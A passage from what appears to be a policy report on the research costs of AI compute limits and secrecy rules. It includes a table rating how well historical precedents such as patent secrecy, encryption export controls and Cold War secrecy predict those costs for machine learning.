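Most university groups would fall below the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors would visit shared facilities such as Isambard-AI, but they could approve academic projects there. The price of chips is a bigger concern. A worldwide limit on production would make chips scarcer for everyone, including hospitals and climate scientists. An export control might have the opposite effect in America, because companies that cannot sell to China would have more chips left for domestic customers.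 Researchers in the excluded countries would face the shortage, even if their work had nothing to do with frontier AI.

A government could offset some of this by reserving chips for universities. That would cost money, but it would not require anyone to decide which papers are dangerous.

### How far each cost transfers

In the table, "fully" means the cause would be present in much the same form, "partly" means its presence would depend on the rule or on who is affected, and "misleading" means the precedent would give a false estimate. The confidence ratings are judgements about the evidence, not statistical measures.

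| Cost | Evidence | Condition that produced it | Does it transfer to machine learning? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost follow-on work from open research | 29 to 41 per cent fewer citations during patent secrecy | Outsiders lost something its inventor would have published | Fully for universities and open developers; the studies may understate the effect of short delays | Medium |
| Lost follow-on work from company methods | The same patent studies | As above | Misleading; the leading companies already withhold most of these methods, so the studies overstate the loss | High |
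| Researchers avoiding a subject | Surveys and publication records of scientists with ties to China; anecdotes from cryptography | Severe penalties, unclear limits and other subjects to move to | Partly; likely under a rule about purpose or nationality, slight under a limit on training compute | Medium |
| Weakness built into shared products | FREAK and Logjam | The law encouraged companies to put weak settings into common software | Misleading for secrecy and most chip controls; partly for compulsory devices inside chips | High |
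| Defenders and safety researchers losing tools | Early results from AI security tools; studies that needed open weights | Defenders had no equivalent tool | Partly; the encryption controls probably understate it | Low |
| Hidden dangers and errors | Plutonium injections and fallout | The organisation that created the danger also controlled the information | Fully for tests inside companies; partly for models on public sale | Medium |
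| Secrecy that outlasts its reason | 311 of 4,837 wartime orders recorded as lifted individually | Officials could impose secrecy more easily than lift it | Fully as a habit; each old secret would probably do less harm | High |
| Companies moving work abroad | Growth of foreign encryption products; RSA's Australian subsidiary | A few programmers could do the work anywhere | Partly; overstated for frontier laboratories, closer for small firms | Medium |
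| Customers and experts going elsewhere | Rival satellite systems; departures after the China Initiative | Users feared losing access, or scientists felt unwelcome | Partly; depends on whether the rule excludes allies and foreign staff | Medium |
| Costlier experiments | Research on engineered mice; a small survey of academics | Researchers could not afford a basic tool | Neither precedent measures it, so both understate it for a worldwide chip limit | Low |
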